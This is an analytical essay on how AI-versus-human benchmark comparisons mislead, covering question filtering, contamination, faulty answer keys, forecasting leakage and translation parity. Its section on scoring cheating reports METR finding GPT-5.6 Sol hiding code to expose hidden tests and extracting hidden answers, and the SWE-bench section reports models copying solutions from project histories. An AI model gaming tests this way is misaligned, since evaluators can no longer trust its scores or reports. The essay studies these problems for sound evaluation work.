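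Removing the questions that certain models answer correctly favours people over those models. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and an expert can answer 70. If the organisers remove the 60 that the model got right, and the expert can answer 24 of the remaining 40, the model's score falls from 60% to 0% and the expert's from 70% to 60%. The gap grows from 10 points to 60, although neither's ability has changed. The rule also retains questions with a wrong official answer, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

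The four models named above scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low scores were "partially by design", but they also say the results show a significant gap between models and human experts. The size of that gap means little because the models are being compared with all the contributors together, each of whom needed to know the answers only to their own questions. A mathematician would fail most of the questions about hummingbird anatomy or the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew.

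The filter only partly explains the low scores. The organisers didn't use Grok 2 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in the filter, yet these models scored only 3.0% and 6.6%. Either the questions were hard for that generation of models in general, or the models had the same gaps in their knowledge. The filter doesn't directly penalise newer models, so a rise in scores between the two generations partly reflects how the organisers chose the questions.

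### Puzzles that two people solved

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the game-like environments of ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzles in which coloured grids change according to an unstated rule. The player has to infer the rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give "easy for humans, hard for AI" as a design guideline. They tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. ARC Prize's post announcing the results, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), has the heading "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2". It says that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle and that puzzles with fewer than two solvers were "considered too challenging".

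The heading is true of people collectively, but the selection rule guarantees it. The sources give several other figures for human performance:

| Human score | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | Final puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts, aggregated by puzzle |
| 62% | Successful attempts on all candidates, including rejected ones |
| 60% | Average for the human panel, as reported at the launch |
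| 53% or lower | Estimated average on the puzzles used to rank AI models |

The 60% comes from Johnivan (2025), *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. The lowest figure comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, which takes the average number of people who solved each of these puzzles, about 4.8 as read from a chart, and divides it by the nine or more who tried. The post suggests that the 75% is higher because it includes the training puzzles, which are easier.

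Counting a puzzle as solved if any two people solve it would produce a high score even without excluding any puzzles. If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of one another, the chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.998

*ARCANA* (2026) is a benchmark of 200 puzzles based on analogies. Its human participants averaged 69%, but at least two of them solved each of 192 puzzles (96%). The other eight stayed in the benchmark. Only one of six participants solved one of those eight, because that person knew Kepler's second law of planetary motion.

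The collective score also rises with the number of people tested. *H-ARC* (2024) found that 98.8% of the puzzles in the original ARC-AGI could be solved by at least one of about ten people recruited online, and noted that this share would be higher if 1,000 people tried each puzzle. An equivalent AI score would count a puzzle as solved if any two of ten models solved it.

The rule therefore favours people by removing puzzles that most of them fail. According to the forum post, more than 300 candidate puzzles had fewer than two solvers. An AI system would get no credit for solving them. Some very hard puzzles also pass the rule by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, there is a 26% chance that at least two will succeed.

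Whether AI is ahead of people now depends on which human score is used. When ARC Prize published its results in May 2025, no leading model scored above 5%, so AI trailed people on all of these human scores. The forum post reports that a version of Google's Gemini later reached 85%, which is 15 points below the collective human score but 25 points above the human average from the launch.

The average is also an imperfect measure of ability. Participants got a fixed payment plus $5 for each puzzle they solved in a 90-minute session, so they had a financial reason to skip a hard puzzle and look for an easier one. With more time or a different incentive, they might have averaged well above 60%.

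ARC Prize has good reason to require two solvers for each puzzle, because the rule removes broken or impossible puzzles that would limit how high an AI system could score, and it supports the claim that humans can solve each one. The claim that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 rests on the same rule, since *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) considered only environments that at least two of ten people had completed. But the resulting 100% is not comparable to the score of a single AI system. For the original ARC-AGI, the comparable human figures were the 97% and 98% that two individuals scored on the private puzzles, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports, and even those two were probably not typical of the public.

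### Questions with checkable answers

Most AI tests also favour questions whose answers are easy to check. Humanity's Last Exam required short, verifiable answers and banned open-ended questions, because a program had to mark thousands of responses from every new model. Programming tests use automatic checks for the same reason.

This rule probably favours AI. Developers can train a model on problems of this kind by rewarding it automatically for each correct answer, but they have no such signal for whether a research question is worth asking or a client will be satisfied in a year. Margondai and colleagues find that AI has overtaken expert baselines mainly on tasks that are bounded, well specified and possible to evaluate. They believe that people keep an advantage in long projects and truly new problems. This pattern may be real, but it is partly a result of what researchers can measure,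 because without a clear way to mark the work, nobody can easily show whether AI has overtaken people.

The rule also limits what a high score can show. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on their exam would indicate expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. An example of the difference is the agents that did all the engineering for two research projects but had both papers rejected.

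### When hard cases are the right sample

A test set needs to resemble everyday work only if the claim is about everyday work. If ARC Prize wants to show that some puzzles are easy for people and hard for AI, it should look for those puzzles. A sample selected this way can show that such puzzles exist, but not how common they are or how large the gap between people and AI is on puzzles in general.

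Margondai and colleagues object that the published diagnostic puzzles in Microsoft's MAI-DxO study were "selected for diagnostic extremity". This is a valid objection to claims about medicine in general, but not to claims about difficult cases. A hospital that wants help with patients whom several specialists have failed to diagnose should test a system on such patients, because a random sample from general practice would include almost none of them.

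Even for that hospital, the journal's cases are not quite the right sample. Editors choose instructive cases with a known answer, while some of the hospital's patients may never get a diagnosis. Because the cases all have remarkable diagnoses, they also can't show how a system treats ordinary patients. Someone with a headache rarely has a disease that a journal would write about, but a system that is good at finding rare diseases might send her for a series of expensive scans.

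A team that wants to support both kinds of claim can include many hard cases and report them separately. Suppose it tests the AI system and the experts from the earlier example on 500 typical and 500 atypical cases. The experts would lead by 85% to 77.5% overall, but that average applies only where half of the patients are atypical. Other sites can weight the separate results by their own mix of patients. The AI system would lead by 91.5% to 89% at a clinic where 10% of patients are atypical, while the experts would lead by 86% to 81% at a referral centre where 40% are atypical.

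## Old data and answers already known

Researchers enrolled patients prospectively, as they arrived, in only nine of the 81 imaging studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed. Six of the nine tested the AI system in a real clinical setting, which Nagendran and colleagues took to mean that the system was part of the clinic's routine, for example inside the software where radiologists write their reports.

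The other 72 studies were retrospective, meaning they used old records, which saves a lot of time. If a hospital sees 100 collapsed lungs a year, a prospective study needs a year to collect 100 cases, while a team using the archive may need a week. But by the time an X-ray is in the archive, someone has usually diagnosed and treated the patient, and traces of the diagnosis or treatment can get into the test.

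### Missing records, shortcuts and repeated attempts

Hospitals store X-rays to treat patients, not to test classifiers. Suppose a team tests a classifier on stored X-rays, using same-day CT scans as the reference standard. Doctors order a CT when they are worried or unsure, so most patients with a normal-looking X-ray drop out of the study. The team may also drop incomplete records. If 700 of 1,000 X-rays remain and the classifier is right on 90% of them, the paper will report 90% accuracy. If the classifier would have been right on only 60% of the missing 300, its accuracy for all the patients was 81%.

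A classifier may also learn to recognise something that accompanies the disease in the records instead of the disease itself. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described an example in 2020. In a widely used public collection of chest X-rays, most images that showed a pneumothorax also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network trained on the collection had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 for cases with a drain but only 0.77 for cases without one, where the patient still needs a diagnosis.

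A model can even use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Neural networks identified which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every other image, without examining the lungs, would have given an area under the curve of 0.86.

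A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.93 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University. Zech and colleagues then removed the shortcut by making pneumonia equally common at the two training hospitals, and the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on those from the training hospitals. These networks are now old, but any system that learns from labelled records can pick up a shortcut in the same way.

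Developers who have the answers can also keep adjusting a system until it scores well. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a classifier on the same 300 X-rays, and each version would be right 85% of the time in the long run. Chance alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the best of the 20 will score around 89% if their errors are independent. Versions of one system tend to make similar errors, so the gain is usually smaller. If the team reports only the best score, the version that earned it will probably do worse on new patients. A prospective study prevents this if the team fixes the system at the start, before the answers exist.

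### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Google developed a system that uses photographs of the eye to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In a retrospective test on images from Thailand's national screening programme, published in 2019, its sensitivity was 97%, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. Its specificity was slightly lower than theirs, at 96% compared with 98%.

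Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then studied what happened when 11 Thai clinics began to use the system, and published their findings in 2020. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to an ophthalmologist, and results could take up to ten weeks. The system was supposed to give a result within minutes, but it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images because their quality was too low to grade. Most of the clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses complained that the system rejected some images they could read themselves.

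Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another site, even if their eyes were healthy, and often missed a day's work to do so. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. The sensitivity and specificity from the retrospective test measured only how accurately retinas were read, so they could not have revealed these problems.

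The system's accuracy mostly held up. In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system had a sensitivity of 91% for sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for retina specialists who reviewed the images, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The earlier retrospective test used a broader definition of disease, so its 97% is not directly comparable with the 91%. Google has since licensed the system to companies in Thailand and India. The retrospective test predicted fairly well how accurately the system would read clear photographs, but it was a poor guide to how many patients would get a result.

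### Contamination in language models

A language model's training data may contain the test questions or their answers, which is known as contamination. Developers train these models on much of the public web, where people post exam papers, benchmark files and worked solutions. A model may then recall an answer that a person taking the same test has to work out. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and found that leading models had been trained on some of them.

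Repeated testing can inflate scores even if the model has never seen the questions. Like the team with 20 classifiers, developers try many versions of a model and keep those that do well on popular benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions on a leaderboard based on users' votes before it released Llama 4.

One way to detect contamination is to compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training cut-off, the date its training data end. In 2023 the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 but none of the ten recent ones. Newer models can solve difficult, newly written contest problems, as the AtCoder finals showed. Microsoft's 56 held-out cases for MAI-DxO were a similar safeguard. A drop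 after the cut-off does not prove contamination, because the newer questions may be harder. The absence of a drop doesn't rule it out either, because developers often continue training after the stated date.

Researchers can also reword the questions or change the names and numbers in them. A model that has memorised only the original wording will then do worse. This check can miss a model that has learned the solution in a more general form. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions, and it matched GPT-4's scores on several benchmarks. The usual filters, which look for matching text, did not catch the reworded questions.

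Oren and colleagues (2024) developed a check for whether a model has trained on a benchmark file, and it needs no new questions. The order of questions in the file is usually arbitrary, so a model that hasn't trained on it should give the published order about the same probability as any other. A model that consistently gives the published order a higher probability has almost certainly trained on the file. But the check needs the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold, and it can miss a model that trained on the questions in a different order.

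The organisers of a private test set keep its questions off the web. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 school mathematics problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the public ones, but the scores of the leading models of the time hardly dropped. The leading models had apparently learned to solve such problems, whether or not they had also seen the public ones.

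Outsiders can't check a private test set for errors, and they have to trust whoever has access to it. In January 2025 the research institute Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that it had kept the agreement.

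### How forecasts about the past leak the answer

Published answers cannot contaminate a forecasting test if the events have not happened yet, but waiting for the outcomes takes months. Researchers therefore often use backtesting, in which they ask models about past events and tell them to forecast as if the outcome were still unknown. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how the outcome can leak into such a test even if it is not in the training data.

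The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose a team in 2026 keeps only the questions from 2024 whose answers are already known. One asks whether a certain company will close by 2030. The team can know the answer in 2026 only if the company has closed, because otherwise it could still close before the deadline. A model could get every question of this kind right by always answering yes.

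The problem gets worse if researchers write the questions afterwards from news reports, because people rarely report on things that did not happen. Paleka and colleagues examined four sets of forecasting questions, including one from Paleka's earlier work, and found that such leaks were a practical concern. Researchers can partly fix this by adding slightly altered versions of the questions that have the opposite answer.

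Search engines can also leak the outcome. Researchers often limit a model's searches to pages from before the forecast date, but the engine ranks those pages using current information. In one example, a search limited to earlier dates returned an article about how the Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of what happened in Washington on 6 January 2021, so its appearance in the results hinted that something would happen.

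In finance, a model can do well in a backtest because its training data included which shares went up. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends strict limits on the dates of the training data and explanations that cite only evidence published before the decision. These precautions help, but most researchers cannot inspect a commercial model's training data.

### Live forecasting tournaments

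A live tournament removes most of this leakage, because the forecasts come in before anyone knows the outcome. Metaculus (2026), a platform where people estimate the probabilities of future events, runs a series called FutureEval that compares AI systems ("bots") with ten professional forecasters ("Pros"). In the spring round, Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It combined the ten best bots' forecasts into one forecast and the Pros' into another. It chose these bots using only questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not be selected for lucky guesses on the questions both groups answered.

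The comparison uses the log score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the Pros is

100 × (ln p_bots − ln p_Pros)

If the bots gave 60% to something that happened and the Pros gave it 75%, the bots score about −22. Zero means that the two did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores for each season:

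| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | Statistically significant win for Pros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. The Pros have won every season, but the latest result is practically a tie. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval of roughly six points either way, so either side could have a small real lead.

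The near-tie applies to the best bots and not to AI forecasters in general, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Among individuals, four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

In another contest, the Metaculus Cup, a bot won for the first time on 5 September 2026, after four months of competition among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other bots came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

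The Cup averages each forecaster's score over the time a question is open, then adds up the points from all the questions. Suppose a bot gives 80% to something that happens, while the other entrants typically give 60%. The bot earns about 29 points if it makes its forecast when the question opens, but only about 14 if it waits until halfway through. The scoring therefore rewards entering early, answering every question and keeping up with the news, as well as good judgement. Bots have a real advantage in the first three because they don't get tired, but that doesn't mean they judge each question better.

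A high rank in the Cup can be less impressive than it seems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%, but also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, in the bottom half. Winning is more impressive, since no frequent participant did better, but the entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests. Metaculus also allows human entrants to use AI tools, so the people in the Cup may have had AI help.

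Sometimes the AI forecasts are live but the human baseline is old. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on the newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

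The questions in all of these contests are mostly about events a few months away. It will take years to find out whether AI can match people at forecasting several years ahead. Success in these contests may also not carry over to conditional questions, such as how a law would affect crime rates if parliament passed it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that a test about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, and that experts still thought top superforecasters were ahead.

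### Problems nobody has solved

Mathematicians can test AI on problems with no known answer, as long as the problems really are unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. His site labelled the problems "open" only because he did not know of a solution.

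AI systems have since produced new proofs, but readers can't tell from a list of successes how often the systems fail. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Companies also often leave out the cost and how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose the problems, the harness and the budget in advance. Bloom selected 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

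The AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of model use and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems under these rules, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra under looser conditions, and kept those results out of the benchmark score:

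| | Benchmark run | All attempts, including the benchmark run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions | One attempt per problem, $300 limit | Repeated attempts, with larger budgets and varied harnesses |
| Total cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Problems solved by GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |

Astra solved the three extra problems in only four of ten attempts. Each solution cost more than $300, and one cost $363. An announcement could truthfully give $363 as the price of solving an open problem, but Epoch AI spent about $44,000 per problem solved, including failed attempts.

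AI can do more than the 3% score shows. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs from OpenAI that month. The score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem filled 18 pages in ordinary language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

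The 17 solutions could also contaminate future results, since later models may train on them. For each new model, Epoch AI can exclude the problems solved before that model's training cut-off and compare all models on the rest. The remaining problems will tend to be the hardest, so the test will gradually become less useful for telling models apart.

The benchmark also has no human baseline, so Astra's results don't show whether it is better or worse than mathematicians in general. Astra solved two problems that mathematicians had not solved and failed on the other 66, but nobody gave a group of mathematicians the same problems and 72 hours for each. They might well have solved none.

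A project called First Proof tests AI on problems that mathematicians have recently solved in their own research but not yet published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on seven of the ten problems in its second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade. Humans can solve these problems, but each human solution came from someone who had chosen the question and could take as long as they needed.

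## How answers are marked and scores compared

To mark the answers in a comparison study, a team needs to know which patients had the disease, but it often can't be sure. It has to rely on a reference standard, and a clinician or AI system that disagrees with the standard loses marks even if the standard is wrong. The team then has to work out whether the gap between the two scores is larger than chance would produce.

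### Biopsies, follow-up and expert panels

Medical researchers mostly use these reference standards:

| Reference standard | What decides the answer | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biopsy | A pathologist examines tissue under a microscope | Doctors take tissue only from patients they already suspect of having the disease |
| Follow-up | Whether the disease appears over the next months or years | The disease may have started after the image was taken, or healed unnoticed |
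| Expert panel | Several specialists look at the image and agree or vote | The specialists may share the same mistakes |

A biopsy is usually the most accurate way to check a diagnosis, but a study that relies on biopsies alone can miss cancers that an AI system correctly detected. Suppose a system flags a mammogram that two radiologists have cleared. Nobody will take a biopsy, so the study will either exclude the woman or count the flag as a false alarm. If the team instead follows her for two years and a cancer appears where the system marked it, they can count the flag as correct. Many teams therefore use biopsies for suspicious cases and follow-up for the rest.

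A panel is the cheapest option because it needs only the images. Three senior radiologists together usually make fewer mistakes than one, so a panel can help show that an AI system is more accurate than a typical radiologist. But it can't show that the system is more accurate than the panel, which scores 100% by definition. If the system detects a faint collapsed lung that all three radiologists missed, the study counts this as an error. To show that the system is better than the panel, a team needs information the panel did not have, such as a CT scan or what later happened to the patient.

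### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a panel labels 1,000 X-rays and gets 80 of them (8%) wrong. A perfect reader would disagree with the panel on those 80 and score 92%. An AI system trained on the same panel's labels may have learned its habits, such as mistaking skin folds for collapsed lungs, and could do better:

| | Agrees with the 920 correct labels | Agrees with the 80 wrong labels | Score | True accuracy |
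| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect reader | 920 | 0 | 92% | 100% |
| AI system | 895 | 55 | 95% | 92% |

The paper would report that the AI system beat the perfect reader by 3 points, when it was really 8 points worse.

Wrong labels do less harm if they are unrelated to the mistakes that readers make. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, a reader with a true accuracy of *a* will then score

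a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 8% of the labels are wrong, an AI system that is right 95% of the time scores 87.8%, and a radiologist who is right 90% of the time scores 83.6%. Both scores are too low, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.2, but the more accurate reader still scores higher.

### Programming tests that fail correct programs

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified is a bug report from a public software project. The reference standard is a set of automatic tests that come from the programmers who originally fixed the bug. The model does not see these tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

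OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that the problem description did not mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a program that fixed the bug with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the problem description mentioned only one.

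OpenAI chose problems that a model had found difficult, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so they may have been much closer to the highest achievable score than they seemed.

Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from the software's release notes. Like the AI system that had learned the panel's habits, it was able to gain marks by reproducing a choice in the answer key that an excellent programmer could not have guessed.

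Auditing only the problems that a model fails reveals tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lenient, because a wrong program that passes looks like a success. Medical statisticians call a similar practice discrepant analysis. Researchers recheck only the cases where a new diagnostic test disagreed with the reference standard, so any corrections can only raise the new test's score.

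OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers then judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. This time the faults included lenient tests that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

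An independent audit of the full set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This roughly matches OpenAI's figures, which are 23–25% without the lenient tests.

If nearly a quarter of the tasks were unsolvable, no model could legitimately score much more than 77%. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, but some of the passes were probably undeserved. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The score therefore combines unfair failures with undeserved passes, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct it.

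### The correction of FrontierMath

Mathematics problems with exact answers ought to be easier to mark. In FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, which a script checks. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives an early estimate of 7%, counting ambiguous questions and faulty marking scripts as well as wrong answers.

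Both estimates were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

The early reviewers probably missed so many errors because a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, and few reviewers can spend that long on each. Even the first public example contained a meaningless formula. A reader noticed it and remarked that apparently nobody had reported it before, and the example's author then confirmed the mistake in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

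Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. The errors therefore affected claims about how close AI was to expert mathematicians more than claims that one model was better than another. If every error had made the official answer impossible to reach, a mathematician who solved all the problems would have scored just 58% on the old version. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time, scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems.

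OpenAI points out that better models make errors in a test easier to detect, and the FrontierMath review seems to support this. But using AI models to check a test for AI models carries some risk, because a model is more likely to flag an error that lowers its score than one it shares with the answer key. People can reject false alarms by checking the flagged problems, but they won't find shared errors unless they also check problems that no model flagged.

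### How to score a model that cheats

A model may also get the right answer by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. METR found cheating when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

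The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% (three out of five) if METR discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. In the simplest version of METR's formula, a success rate of *p* on 16-hour tasks implies a horizon of

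h = 16 × p / (1 − p)

That gives about 7, 24 and 64 hours, although the model did exactly the same things each time.

Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure measures what the model achieved legitimately, which an employer would want to know, but may underestimate its ability because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. The amount of cheating may also depend on how METR words its instructions. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

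### Who judged the translations

No program can reliably tell whether a translation is good. Tests of work like this need human markers, such as the experts who graded GDPval's unlabelled deliverables, or a model that replaces them, such as the judge in Microsoft's diagnosis study. In 2018 another team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did, and the dispute that followed was largely about the markers.

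Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay, saw a short piece of Chinese text, typically a sentence, with one English version. They scored how accurately the English conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. Occasionally they were shown a deliberately damaged translation, to catch inattentive workers. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5.

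Other companies made similar claims. *Attaining the Unattainable* (2018), an early reassessment of Microsoft's result, mentions that the translation company SDL said it had "cracked" Russian-to-English translation.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, gave Microsoft's machine translations and the same professional ones to professional translators, without telling them which was which. The translators chose the version that better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, first for single sentences in random order and then for whole news articles:

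| Text shown | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole documents | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The preference for human translations was statistically significant for documents, but the difference for sentences was not. Some errors are visible only in context. In an article about Hong Kong's Ullambana festival, the system translated the name correctly in the first sentence but called it the "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who saw only the second sentence might assume such a festival existed.

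Several other choices had favoured the machine. Half of the Chinese texts in Microsoft's test had been translated from English, and translated texts tend to use simpler language. The human translation was significantly better than the machine's only on texts originally written in Chinese. When Läubli and colleagues had five people rank translations, the two professional translators ranked the human version significantly higher than the machine's, but the three language-technology researchers did not.

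The result also depended on which human translation was used. Läubli and colleagues ordered a second translation from another agency, which edited it heavily to make it read well. This version left out more of the content, and translators no longer rated the human translation significantly more accurate than the machine's. When a bilingual member of the team checked 150 sentences, they found at least one error in 81 sentences of the original human translation, 103 of the second and 118 of the machine translation.

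Läubli and colleagues acknowledge that they used few raters and covered only news in one language pair, but a larger evaluation in 2019 supports their findings. In 2018, the organisers of an annual translation conference found that a system beat the human translation from English to Czech. In 2019, they switched to texts originally written in English and let raters see the context, and the human translation was significantly better than the same system's.

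All of these systems are now obsolete, and large language models translate much better. More recent evaluations have kept professional raters and longer texts. The organisers of the 2025 conference also looked for harder texts, because the usual ones no longer challenged the best systems. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger, 2025) found that published human translations of literature were consistently better than those of the language models tested, but this depended on how the translations were marked. Students using a detailed error checklist rated nearly 60% of the human translations as no better than the machine ones, while evaluators who simply picked the best and worst versions preferred the human translation 80–100% of the time. Literature is harder to translate than news, so human translators may have less of an advantage, or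 none, on everyday texts.

### How precise a score from 337 cases is

Even with perfect marking, a score is an estimate, because another set of cases would have given a different one. Researchers can calculate beforehand how many cases they need to detect a difference that matters. Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 imaging studies and found that only 14 reported such a sample size calculation.

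If a classifier gets 87% right on a test set of the median size, 337 cases, the standard error of its accuracy is

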